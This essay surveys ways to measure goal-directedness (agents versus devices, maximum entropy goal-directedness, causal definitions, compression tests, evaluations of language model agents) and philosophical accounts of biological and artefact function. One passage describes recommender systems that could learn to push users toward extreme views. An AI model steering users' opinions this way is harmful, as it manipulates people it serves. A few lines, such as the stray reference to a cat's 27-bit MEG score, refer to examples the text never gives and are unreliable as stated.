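Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate how probable it is that a system is an agent rather than a device, given how it has behaved. They describe a device by a rule that turns its inputs directly into outputs. They describe an agent by what it tries to maximize, and work out from this what it should do. Before seeing any behavior, they give "agent" and "device" a probability of 1/2 each. If the goal models together gave the observed actions a probability of G, and the device models gave them a probability of D, then by Bayes' rule

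P(agent) = G / (G + D).

The baseline is a whole collection of rules without goals, which is usually much harder to beat than random choice.

Orseau and colleagues tried this out on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four colored balloons, each of which is a candidate goal. The experimenter decides how the triangle moves. A goal model works out the best moves towards its balloon from every square, and assigns some fixed probability to the triangle making one of them. Orseau and colleagues average over the possible values of this probability so that clumsy agents count too. A device model uses only the triangle's last move and the contents of the square ahead, which gives 24 possible situations. In each situation, it starts with equal probabilities for the four moves and updates them as the triangle moves. If the triangle has moved left all ten times it was in a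 situation, the model gives an 11/14 probability that it will move left the next time.

The table shows how many nats it takes to record each journey under the two kinds of model. A nat is about 1.44 bits, and fewer is better.

| What the triangle did | Device models (nats) | Goal models (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
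| Took a roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Headed for the magenta balloon, then went to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 nats favored an agent by about 940 to 1. In situations new to the triangle, the goal model could predict where it would go, whereas the device models had to treat all four moves as equally likely. The goal models also did better on the journey to the blue balloon, even though the triangle took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough.

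A high probability of being a device shows only that the device models predicted better than the goal models, and both may have predicted badly. In the last row, the randomly moving triangle has a 0.92 probability of being a device. But a model that gives each move a probability of 1/4 needs only 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats, so neither the device models nor the goal models pay rent.

The result also depends on which goals are tested. Someone who watched the triangle follow the walls might say it wanted to avoid them. Orseau and colleagues think this impression fades once we see that a simple rule, "when there is a wall in front, turn right", accounts for the same moves. But the four candidate goals did not include avoiding walls, the obvious one to try, so the goal models' 25-nat loss leaves that goal untested.

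Similarly, the triangle that changed its mind about the magenta balloon would have counted as a device if each agent could have only one goal per journey, because the goal models would then have needed 92.1 nats. Orseau and colleagues reduced this to 30.3 by allowing the triangle to change goals with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. Each change of goal adds nats, so an observer still can't fit goals to arbitrary behavior without raising the total.

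Their informal examples include a falling stone, for which they prefer Newton's laws, and a thermostat, which they consider borderline because "start heating if the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. They contrast these with the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network plays well just by reacting to the position on the board, so it is a device in the sense that it turns inputs directly into outputs. But a mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, and saying that it wants to win is much simpler.

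The grid has no move for staying still, so the closest equivalent to a resting stone is a triangle that pushes against the same wall at every step. After twenty steps, the formulas in *Agents and Devices* give 7.5 nats for the device models. If there is only one best move from that square toward each balloon, they give 25.0 nats for the goal models, because a goal model can predict only that the triangle will never make the best move, which leaves the other three moves equally likely. The odds are then about 40 million to one in favor of the triangle being a device.

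A different set of device models would change these odds. If we allow any rule that a computer could follow, one of the rules is "work out the best route to the magenta balloon and take it", which is the goal model written as a device model. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of a planning program to the description. We could avoid this by penalizing rules that take a long time to compute, but they warn that everything might then look like an agent, because the penalty wouldn't apply to the planning in the goal models.

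*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes two further objections. If a system makes only one choice between two options, the description of its behavior is too short for a goal to shorten it. And an observer who considers only what a system actually did may mistake an accident, such as a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, for an agent.

### Improving on random choice

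MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that works even for a single choice. They imagine a mouse that sees a piece of cheese, equally likely to be on its left or its right, and moves one way or the other. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To measure how well the goal of getting the cheese predicts this, we first give the mouse a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. We then consider every level of success the mouse could have, from always missing the cheese to always getting it. For each level, we find the most random way of behaving that would achieve it, so that we assume nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it pursues it. The probability of each move is then proportional to

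exp(β × utility of the move),

where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. If β is 0 it moves at random, and if β is very large it almost always finds the cheese. The best prediction comes from setting β to ln 2, which makes the right move four times as likely as the wrong one. Finally, we take the average log-probability that this model gives to the mouse's moves, and subtract what random choice would give:

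0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19 nats.

A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues call this score maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The cat's total MEG is the 27 bits that the food goal saved over twenty trials, before we counted the bits needed to name that goal.

The score can distinguish a goal from a habit. A mouse that always goes right finds the cheese half the time, as often as if it moved at random, so it scores zero for the goal of getting cheese.

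The score also doesn't depend on the scale of the utility function. In a simpler method that fixes β at 1, doubling the utilities changes the average log-probability for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, even though the mouse wants the same thing. MEG avoids this by trying every β. Because some of these values are negative, a mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that we could give such a mouse a negative score instead. This would be a useful label, but it wouldn't tell us whether the mouse hates cheese or is perfectly bad at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't learn this from behavior.

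Sometimes we suspect that a system has a goal but don't know what it is. For example, a program that recommends videos might be trying to change its users' tastes in some unknown way. We can then take the highest score that any utility function in some class achieves. If the class includes functions of the system's own actions, any predictable system can get the highest possible score, just as the sceptic's tailor-made utility functions fit anything. We can avoid this by considering only functions of the actions' consequences, such as whether the mouse has the cheese. MEG also gives a score of zero for any outcome the system can't affect.

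But a stone can still get a high score, because random choice is as weak a baseline here as it was when we assumed that the stone might turn up in any of four places. If an investigator checks the stone every day and treats those four places as its options, it scores ln 4, or 1.39 nats a day, for the goal of being where it is. If she treats its current place as the only option, it scores ln 1, or zero. Her choice of options therefore determines the score before she measures anything.

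MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated four-by-ten grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes blows it an extra square upward. An optimal agent scored 37.8 nats for the goal the researchers had set. They then made the task easier by extending the goal to more squares.

| Length of the goal region (squares) | Score for the goal the researchers set (nats) | Score for the best goal a neural network found (nats) |
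|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The middle column mostly falls, which makes sense, since more ways of behaving will achieve an easy goal and achieving it is weaker evidence of trying. The last column stays high because the agent always made for the nearest part of the goal region, and the network could find that narrower goal. (In the first row the network's goal scores less than the real one. The search doesn't always find the best goal, so its result is only a lower bound.)

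They also tested agents that sometimes moved at random. When one move in ten was random, the set goal scored only 2.4 nats, but the network found a goal that scored 26.1. The set goal's score was probably low because MEG assumes serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas this agent's random moves were as likely to take it towards the cliff as on a harmless detour. Orseau and colleagues' goal models, which treat all wrong moves alike, might have predicted the agent better. So the goal that best predicts an agent's behavior may not be the one its makers gave it, and it depends on what kinds of mistakes we expect.

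### Changing what actions do

MEG is calculated only from situations that a system actually meets, so two almost identical systems can get very different scores if different first moves lead them to spend the rest of their time in different places. Kenton and colleagues instead look at hypothetical situations, defining an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. The rock that blocks the pipe wouldn't grow if someone fitted a wider pipe, so by this definition it isn't an agent, however well it stops the water.

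Their main example is another mouse, which starts in the middle of three squares. Because of some ice, it ends up on the side it chose with a probability of only 0.75, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

so it should go right. We can change how slippery the ice is, or where the cheese usually is, and work out what a mouse that wants cheese should do.

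| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse chooses right | Choice that the goal predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | Right |

In the second row, a mouse that simply heads for the side where the cheese usually is should go right, while a mouse that wants the cheese should go left and let the ice carry it to the right. No real mouse has had to pass this test, and a mouse would need many trials to learn how the ice worked. But a mouse that passed would clearly show that the goal model predicted something the simpler rule did not.

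We can also use such changes to find out which things the mouse wants for their own sake. Suppose we make the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

This test and the disturbance test give different results for thermostats. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, an ordinary thermostat will run it harder as the room gets colder, which cools the room further. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent. But they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater. They say much the same of AI systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. The training process adapts when the effects of actions change, but the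 trained system usually doesn't unless someone retrains it.

A thermostat owes much of its goal-directedness to its designers. But if we count them as part of the system, we should also count a plumber who chose a rock to block a pipe, since she would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe. The rock would then be part of an agent, although it is exactly like one that rolled there by accident.

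Kenton and colleagues also apply their definition to an earlier proposal for making recommendation systems safer. A system rewarded for clicks might learn to push its users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. The proposal was to reward the system instead for the clicks predicted by a model of the user. Its proponents argued that the system would then have no incentive to influence anyone's opinions. But if researchers build the model from data about how past users reacted to recommendations, a change in how easily people are influenced will change the model, and therefore what the system learns to recommend. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the system is then influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

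MacDermott and colleagues, who were inspired by this work, object that Kenton and colleagues' procedure gives only a yes or a no. They also object that an investigator must first decide which variables count as "mechanisms", which govern how other variables behave, as the slipperiness of the ice does. We can describe the same mouse with or without labelling any variables as mechanisms, and the procedure finds an agent only if we do. But this second objection seems less serious for someone running an experiment, who has to decide what to change anyway.

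### Attributing beliefs as well as goals

The mice in these examples can see the cheese or learn where it usually is. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) considers what happens if we may also choose what a system believes. In the paper's framework, an observer attributes to the system a belief about what kind of environment it is in and a goal, which is an event that counts as success. The attribution is permissible if the system behaves in the way that would make success most likely to happen at least once in that environment. The believed environment needn't resemble the real one.

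Every system has at least one permissible attribution, because we can always choose a belief and a goal that make success impossible, and then every behavior is equally good. McGregor and colleagues also ask which systems we can pick out exactly, by finding a belief and a goal for which no other behavior would be as good. They show that these are the deterministic systems, meaning those that never act at random. We can attribute to any such system the belief that it will lose all chance of success if it ever departs from its actual behavior. This doesn't work for a system that acts at random, because if a mixture of two behaviors is best, each of the two must be just as good by itself.

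A stone that always lies still is deterministic, so it behaves exactly as an agent should if it believes that moving would ruin everything. This is the sceptic's tailor-made goal with a tailor-made belief added. McGregor and colleagues call their result a kind of "no-go theorem" for attempts like *Agents and Devices* to detect agents from their behavior. It shows that such attempts can work only if they restrict or penalize some attributions. Orseau and colleagues restricted them by considering only four goals in a grid whose layout the agent knows.

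McGregor and colleagues' framework has no baseline. They say it lacks a crucial part, Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They doubt it would ever be useful to explain a real agent by saying it believed it must do exactly what it does. They suspect that considering limits on what a system can remember and compute will lead to a way of ranking attributions.

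They also show that we can easily misread a system's beliefs if we ignore its goal. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once. With probability 0.9, its first move succeeds and takes it to room X. Otherwise, the move fails and takes it to room Y. The system can't tell which room it is in. Action A succeeds only in X, and action B only in Y. It should choose B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. An observer who saw it choose B but ignored its goal might think it believed it was in Y, although it is nine times as likely to be in X.

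We can limit the possible attributions by looking inside the system. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) defines when we can consistently treat a machine's internal states as beliefs about facts it can't observe directly. The beliefs must change correctly when the machine receives new information, and the machine must take the actions that would bring the most reward according to those beliefs. The reward exists only in the interpretation, and the machine never observes it.

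### The driftwood sphere

All these measures apply only to systems that do something, or at least could. *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose* discusses how we might recognize optimization in a motionless object. In it, John Wentworth, who devised the naive Bayes test, proposes looking for the shortest program that outputs a complete description of the object. Sometimes this program will have the form "find whatever maximizes this objective, subject to these constraints". If it does, and every program without a maximization would be much longer, the object is well modelled as the result of optimizing for that objective.

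Steve imagines spending decades travelling the world to collect pieces of driftwood that fit together into a sphere with almost no gaps. Wentworth says that the pieces had no such purpose while they were scattered among the world's other driftwood, but that the pile has one.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an observer has a catalogue of a million pieces of driftwood, and fifty of them are in Steve's pile. There are about 2⁷⁸² ways to choose fifty pieces from a million, so she would normally need 782 bits to record which ones he has. But she could write "the fifty that fill a sphere with the least empty space", which might take 100 bits. If his pile is only among the best billion, she needs another 30 bits to say which one it is. Wentworth allows for imperfect piles like this, because people who optimize something rarely get it perfect.

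The maximization would save just as many bits if the same pieces had washed up together by chance, because Wentworth's proposal depends on what the pile is like, not how it got there. As someone spreads the pieces farther apart, the observer needs more bits to say which pieces she means, and the advantage of mentioning the sphere gradually disappears.

Steve objects that a rock is compressible too. We can describe it in far fewer bits than it would take to list the position of every grain, but nobody optimized it for anything. He adds that the shortest description of anything is probably the initial state of the universe and the laws of physics.

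Wentworth replies that we should count only the bits that a maximization saves for an observer who already has some background knowledge. Nobody can calculate Steve's pile from the beginning of the universe, so this description is useless as a baseline. Physicists can express the laws of motion through the principle of stationary action, so an observer who knows this principle saves no bits by restating it for each rock. A rock is compressible because its grains are alike and stick together, and we can say that without claiming the rock maximizes anything. The objection therefore works against a test that looks only for short descriptions, but not against Wentworth's.

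A harder case is a jigsaw puzzle cut from a single board. The description "this board, cut along these lines" explains why the pieces fit together without mentioning maximization. If that is also the shortest description, the puzzle fails the test, although Wentworth thinks that even aliens would see its pieces as meant to fit together.

His own example of a system that passes the test is a neural network trained to play Go. Instead of sending someone the network's millions of parameters, we could tell them its size and the objective it was trained on. They would still need a list of corrections, because training starts from random values, but that list should be shorter than the full list of parameters.

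### What each measure leaves to choice

The last column of the table shows what each measure implies about a stone that never moves.

| Measure | Baseline | Candidate goals | Boundary of the system | Resting stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or device | Rules that turn inputs into outputs | A list chosen in advance | Fixed by the chosen inputs and outputs | A device |
| MEG | Random choice | One goal, or a class of goals about chosen outcomes | Fixed by the variables treated as decisions | Zero or the maximum, depending on its options |
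| Adapting to changed effects | The same system before the change | Any variable in the causal model | With or without the system's makers | Not an agent |
| Optimal for some environment | None | Every goal, combined with every belief | Fixed by the chosen inputs and outputs | Acts as if moving would ruin everything |
| Shortest program | Programs without a maximization | Anything the observer can state briefly | A single piece or the whole pile | Not optimized |

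The boundary can even change how many agents there are. Kenton and colleagues describe an AI system in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. Their procedure finds two agents with different goals if we describe the parts separately, but only one if we leave out the details. They also found that it wrongly merges a person and a robot into a single agent if the two share a goal.

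Some of these choices are less worrying than they look. An investigator in any science has to draw a boundary, and she can write down her list of goals before she collects any data. The baseline matters more, since changing it can move a stone's score from zero to the maximum even though the stone does nothing. Of the five, the comparison with devices comes closest to the "paying rent" test, because a goal has to predict the system better than rules that could also predict it well. Its main weakness is that it uses only the system's past behavior. The obvious remedy is to change the system's surroundings, as Kenton and colleagues do, and then score both kinds of model on how well they predict what it does next. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a similar improvement to MEG but leave it to future work.

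### Tests on language models

Large language models are difficult to measure in these ways. MacDermott and colleagues warn that we would learn little by calculating a model's MEG for the text it writes, because that text is the model's action. A model that always gave the same answer to the same question could get the highest score, whatever that answer was.

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model a task and checking whether it acts as though it wanted to complete it. But a model might fail because it isn't able to do the task. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) therefore measures how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Suppose a model looks up a number correctly 90% of the time and adds correctly 80% of the time. If its errors are independent and it fully uses both abilities, it should succeed at 72% of tasks that require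 one look-up and one addition. If it succeeds at only 50%, it seems not to be using them fully.

Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. The result applies to models available in early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Combining two abilities may also be a separate ability that some of the models lacked.

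Their comparison works in the opposite direction from MEG. It measures how far a model falls short of an ideal agent with the same abilities, rather than how much it improves on random choice. The result shows that expecting these models to pursue their tasks wholeheartedly would have been too optimistic, but it doesn't show whether the goal predicted their behavior better than some rule without goals would have.

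*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to a comparison of this kind. The researchers first tested what their agent could do, then changed its environment in ways that left the task equally difficult. The changes made little difference, though they should have confused an agent that had only learned a fixed series of moves, as moving the bar would confuse a mouse that had learned to take exactly four steps. The agent also coped well with tasks in which it had to achieve one thing in order to achieve another. Both results are what we would expect if the agent had a goal, but not if it had only learned a fixed series of moves.

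The researchers also used activation probes, which are simple programs that try to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity, to test whether the agent represented facts relevant to its goal before and after it reasoned about what to do. The probes could provide evidence that behavior alone can't, although a network may contain information that it never uses.

The agent did worse on harder tasks, as we would expect of almost any agent with limited abilities. But goal-like things unrelated to its task also affected its behavior. Someone who assumed it cared only about the task would not have predicted this, while someone who thought it was simply drawn to anything that looked like a goal would have. Neither description accounts for all the results, so an observer would probably predict the agent best by expecting it to pursue its task unless something that looks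 like a goal distracts it.

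## Functions of hearts, stones and forks

People also attribute purposes to things that don't pursue anything. A fork is for eating with, though it does nothing until someone picks it up. A heart is for pumping blood, whether or not we think of it as wanting to pump. Philosophers use the word "function" for what a part, organ or tool is for, as distinct from whatever else it does. A heart also thumps and adds about 300 grams to its owner's weight, and a stone flattens the grass beneath it. Anyone who says that the heart is for pumping blood but the stone isn't for flattening grass needs to explain the difference.

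### Being there because of what it does

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a definition that covers organs and tools alike. The function of a thing is to do Z if

- the thing is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a result of the thing's being there.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and their blood circulates because they have hearts. Nobody thinks that animals have hearts because hearts thump. A fork meets both conditions too. Its owner keeps it because she can eat with it, and she can eat with it because she has it.

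Christopher Boorse replied in 1976 with a counterexample about a leaking hose. A scientist connects a laser to a supply of chlorine gas with a rubber hose. The hose breaks, and before he can mend it he breathes in the gas and passes out. Gas escapes because of the break, and the break is still there because the escaping gas stopped him from mending it. On Wright's definition, the break's function is therefore to release chlorine.

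Bedau thought that a marble in a bowl has no purpose because its movement benefits nobody. He also described a stick that floats down a stream and catches on a rock, where the backwash it creates pins it in place. The stick stays because it makes backwash, so making backwash should be its function. The same reasoning applies to a heavy stone in the stream. It stays because it presses on the bed hard enough for friction to hold it, and it presses on that part of the bed because it is there.

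A thing can fail to meet Wright's conditions, so they aren't trivial in the way a tailor-made utility function is. If the stone stays because it presses on the bed, the current should carry away a much lighter stone of the same size. But someone who understands friction already expects this, and she expects nothing more when she hears that pressing on the bed is the stone's "function". For example, she has no reason to think that the stone's layers or shape help it press. Someone who learns that a heart is for pumping blood, however, gains reason to expect that its parts and shape help it pump.

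### What natural selection adds

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed a stricter account in the 1980s, on which a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favored it. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, illustrates this selected-effects account with zebra stripes, which deter biting flies from landing. Earlier zebras with stripes left more offspring than those without because the stripes deterred flies, and today's zebras inherited them. Zebras therefore have stripes now because stripes deterred flies in the past, which doesn't require an effect to bring about its own cause.

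This account excludes the break in the hose, the stick and the stone in the stream, because none of them had ancestors that outbred their rivals. It also explains malfunction, the failure of a thing to do what it is for. A heart's history determines what it is for, but only its present condition determines whether it can do it, so a heart that can't pump may still be for pumping. (Whether it follows that the heart ought to pump is a separate question.)

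A function in this sense doesn't have to explain why every member of a species has the trait. Among ruffs, a kind of wading bird, about 1% of males look like females. Garson counts their unusual features as functional because selection can maintain a trait at a very low frequency.

The account originally applied only to things that reproduce. Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, dropped this requirement. On his version, something has a function if it lasted longer than its rivals because of what it did. Brain cells don't have offspring, but some survive longer than others because of their connections. A baby may try several cries and keep the piercing one that brings its father. The wider account might also apply to the parts of ecosystems. Dussault and Bouchard (2025), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, argue that it avoids some of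 the objections to using the older account there.

Critics objected that Garson's theory also gives functions to stones. On a beach where soft stones wear away first, the stones that remain are there because they are hard. Yet nobody would say that their hardness is for withstanding erosion, or that a hard stone has malfunctioned if it wears away. Garson now replies that functions arise only within a population, which he defines as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Brain cells can affect one another in this way, but a hard stone seems to last just as long whether or not a soft one is beside it.

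It is doubtful that this is true of real beaches. Waves throw stones together, and the hard ones help to grind down the soft ones. Garson would then have to explain how much stones must affect one another before they count as a population. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, argues that supporters of the wider account have not yet found a workable definition, and he defends Millikan's view that only things that are in some sense copies can have functions. (A fork would qualify, as a copy of earlier forks.)

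The rent test rules out a function for the stones' hardness without having to define populations. The fact that hard stones wear away more slowly already predicts that the proportion of hard stones on the beach will rise. Saying that their hardness is for withstanding erosion adds no further prediction.

### A heart that arose by chance

Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, the molecules form an exact copy of a living man. Ramana and colleagues discuss a version in which the copy is of Ramana. The copy's heart pumps as well as his does. But the copy has no ancestors, so on the selected-effects account its heart has no function.

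Steve, one of the people in the dialogue, says many philosophers accept this result, although he finds it unattractive. Ramana thinks evolution explains how anything as improbable as a heart came to exist, but he wants to know what it is about a heart that makes it for pumping, and the copy's heart has that too.

Garson has a possible reply, since he follows Millikan in treating the account as a theoretical definition, like "water is H₂O". Such a definition describes what functions are in nature, not what people have in mind when they talk about them. More than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, William Harvey knew what the heart was for, just as people recognized water before chemists knew what it was made of. If this is right, our reaction to an imaginary heart in a swamp is weak evidence about what functions are.

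A surgeon could operate on the copy without settling the question. She would expect the same valves and blood pressure as in Ramana, and she would know what to repair. But a biologist who assumed that the heart had evolved would wrongly expect its owner to have had parents with hearts, and the heart to have grown in an embryo.

*Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* distinguishes between using function claims to explain how a complex system works and using them to explain why one of its parts exists. With ordinary hearts, nobody has to choose between these uses. The claim that the copy's heart "is for pumping" pays rent if the surgeon uses it to describe how the body works, but it misleads the biologist if he takes it to be about ancestry.

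### What a part contributes to the whole

Cummins's *Functional analysis* (1975) defines a part's function as what it contributes to whichever ability of a larger system we want to explain. The heart pumps, the lungs supply oxygen and the vessels carry blood, and together these explain how a body feeds its cells. The definition doesn't depend on history, so the copy's heart has the same function as any other.

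But almost anything can have a function of this kind. Stones in a river contribute to its ability to build a delta by slowing the water. Cummins answered that an analysis is worth more if the abilities of the parts are much simpler than the ability of the whole and different in kind from it, and if the way the parts fit together explains much of that ability.

This is close to the rent test, because it makes the value of an analysis a matter of degree. If you already know that a riverbed slows the water, you learn little from hearing that each of its ten thousand stones slows the water slightly. But learning how the heart and lungs work together adds a great deal if all you knew was that blood carries oxygen.

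Cummins's account has more trouble with malfunction. Garson describes a similar "minimal" sense of function, in which a kneecap's function is an activity it makes possible, such as straightening the leg. In this sense, a crushed kneecap no longer does what it did before, but it isn't malfunctioning.

*Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions* (2023) offers a possible remedy by defining a thing's function as a typical way in which things of its type contribute to some ability of a larger system. A crushed kneecap still has the function of helping the leg to straighten, because kneecaps typically do that. But if a disease crippled nearly everyone's knees, kneecaps would no longer typically do so, and we would have to say that hardly anyone's were malfunctioning, unless we included earlier generations when deciding what is typical.

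In 2009, Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed an organizational account, on which a part has a function if it helps to maintain an organized system that in turn maintains the part. A heart pumps blood to its own muscle as well as to the rest of the body, and the muscle would soon die without that blood. The copy's heart would therefore have a function almost as soon as it started beating. The stone in the stream has no function, because it doesn't maintain any system on which it depends. Reproductive organs are harder to explain on this account, since an animal can live for years without them.

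### What a student can infer

The accounts disagree about what makes it true that a heart is for pumping, but a student can use the claim without choosing among them. Suppose a teacher tells a student who has never seen a heart that it moves blood, thumps and warms the chest a little. She doesn't yet know which of these effects its structure is suited to produce. If she learns that it is for pumping, she can predict a good deal about what she will find inside one and what happens when one fails.

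| Question | Answer to expect if the heart is for pumping | Answer to expect if it is for thumping |
|---|---|---|
| Are there valves that let blood through in only one direction? | Yes | No reason to expect any |
| Is the wall thicker on the side that supplies the whole body than on the side that supplies the lungs? | Yes | No reason to expect a difference |
| Can a badly leaking valve make its owner breathless? | Yes | No |
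| Could someone live with an implanted pump that doesn't beat? | Yes | No, if thumping is what keeps her alive |

Some patients do live with pumps that push blood continuously and leave them almost without a pulse.

To put invented numbers on her gain, say that the student faces ten such questions. If she has no idea what the heart is for, she gives each answer a probability of 1/2 and needs 10 bits to record them. If she uses the function to give her preferred answers a probability of 0.9, and gets nine right, the record takes

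9 × 0.152 + 3.322 ≈ 4.69 bits.

Picking pumping from a list of eight possible functions takes another 3 bits, so her net gain is about 2.3 bits. A function passes the test by helping to answer many questions. With only three questions, she would have had a small net loss even if she got them all right.

She learned more from "the heart is for pumping blood" than she would have from "the heart pumps blood". She learned that the heart's structure suits pumping better than anything else it does, which she would not have learned from a list of the heart's effects. If she had already known this, the words "is for" would have added only information about the heart's history.

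Such inferences can reveal things that nobody has yet observed, as Harvey's did. He argued in 1628 that the heart drives out more blood in half an hour than the whole body contains. By modern figures, it pumps about 70 millilitres per beat at about 70 beats a minute, or 4.9 litres a minute, which is nearly all the blood an adult has. The body can't make new blood that fast, so the same blood must return. Harvey inferred that it passes from the arteries to the veins, although he couldn't see how. Marcello Malpighi saw the connecting vessels through a microscope in 1661.

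Function claims can also help when there is no sharp answer about what a thing is for. Steve gives the example of early wings that were changing from balancing aids or seed-gatherers into aids to gliding. On a view like Dennett's, there was no exact moment when they came to be for gliding. But an observer would still predict better by expecting the animal to glide or gather seeds than by expecting it to squeeze into small spaces.

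### Stories about adaptation

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin argued in 1979 that biologists find functions too easily. They named their paper after the spandrels of San Marco in Venice, the tapering spaces between the rounded arches under its domes. Putting a dome on arches always creates such spaces, but the mosaics in San Marco fill them so well that a visitor might suppose the architect made the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin accused many biologists of assuming that each trait evolved for some use. These biologists often accepted a story about a trait's use merely because natural selection could have worked that way, and if the story failed they told another, so nothing could count against the assumption that the trait had a function.

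One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was David Barash's experiment on mountain bluebirds. While the males from two nests were away looking for food, Barash put a stuffed male near each nest, once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterwards, at intervals of ten days. The returning males attacked the dummy and their own mates much more the first time than later. Barash suggested that this behavior helps a male avoid raising another male's young, which is a danger only before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin replied that the males might simply have learned to ignore the dummy.

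They also reported that other researchers had tried a similar experiment with eastern bluebirds, a closely related species, and had never seen males become aggressive toward their mates. But this makes Barash's story a poor example of an untestable one, because it led people to expect aggression that the eastern bluebirds didn't show.

The claim that zebra stripes deter biting flies has fared better, in two studies that could have counted against it. In 2014, Tim Caro and colleagues compared zebras, horses and asses from different regions and found more striping where biting flies are active for more of the year. In 2019, Caro and another team dressed horses in black, white and striped coats. Far fewer flies landed on the striped coats, while the horses' uncovered heads attracted flies as usual. The coat experiment tested what stripes do now, and the regional comparison gave evidence about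 why they evolved.

Gould and Lewontin were right that an untested story shouldn't get credit just because it is plausible. Their spandrels are also a baseline for judging function claims. If a biologist can explain a trait as a by-product, its supposed function pays rent only if it predicts more than that explanation does. Blood is red because of the iron compound that carries its oxygen, and supposing that it is red to warn us of injuries predicts nothing further.

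### Why children think rocks are pointy

The psychologist Deborah Kelemen found that children attribute functions even more freely. In work published in 1999, she asked American schoolchildren why some rocks are pointy. Seven- and eight-year-olds tended to prefer a purpose (the points stop animals from sitting on the rocks and smashing them) to a physical cause (bits of material had piled up over a long time). This preference had weakened by about age ten.

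Adults don't lose the tendency altogether. In 2009 Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset asked university students to judge explanations as correct or incorrect. Students who had about three seconds for each explanation accepted more false explanations that appealed to a purpose than students who had more time. One such explanation was that the sun gives off heat because warmth nurtures life. *Purposes in law and in life*, by Almeida, Knobe and colleagues, cites this work as evidence that people sometimes have intuitions about purposes that they would reject on reflection.

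The children's explanation of the rocks could have paid rent. If rocks are pointy to keep animals off, we should find fewer pointy ones where there are no animals. But the Moon has plenty of pointy rocks, with no wind or running water to wear them down. A child who hears this might give up the explanation, or she might say that the Moon's rocks are pointy in case animals ever arrive. Her explanation would then no longer predict where pointy rocks are found.

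Intuitions about functions still have some value. Children grow up among spoons, chairs and zips, and asking what these things are for usually teaches them something. They may pick up the habit from such objects and then apply it to rocks. But because people find purposes for rocks so readily, being able to think of a purpose easily for a heart or a fork is no evidence that the purpose passes the "paying rent" test.

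### The fork and the doorstop

A fork is a useful test for accounts of function. Suppose a visitor has to find a small steel object in a house with eight rooms. If she knows only its size and weight, she gives each room a probability of 1/8, so finding it in any of them has a surprisal of 3 bits. If she knows that it is a fork, she might give the kitchen a probability of 0.9, and finding it there has a surprisal of only 0.152 bits. The reduction of 2.85 bits is less than the 4 bits needed to name a fork from a list of sixteen kinds of object. But knowing that it is a fork also lets her predict that it has prongs and a handle, and that its owner will wash it after meals and replace it if the prongs break.

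She learns nothing about how the fork will move by itself. If it slides off the table, she expects it to fall like any other piece of steel of that size and shape. Saying that a cat wants food predicts what the cat will do, but saying that a fork is for eating with mostly predicts what the fork looks like and what people will do with it. A critic who only watches an unattended fork will therefore wrongly conclude that the description fails the "paying rent" test.

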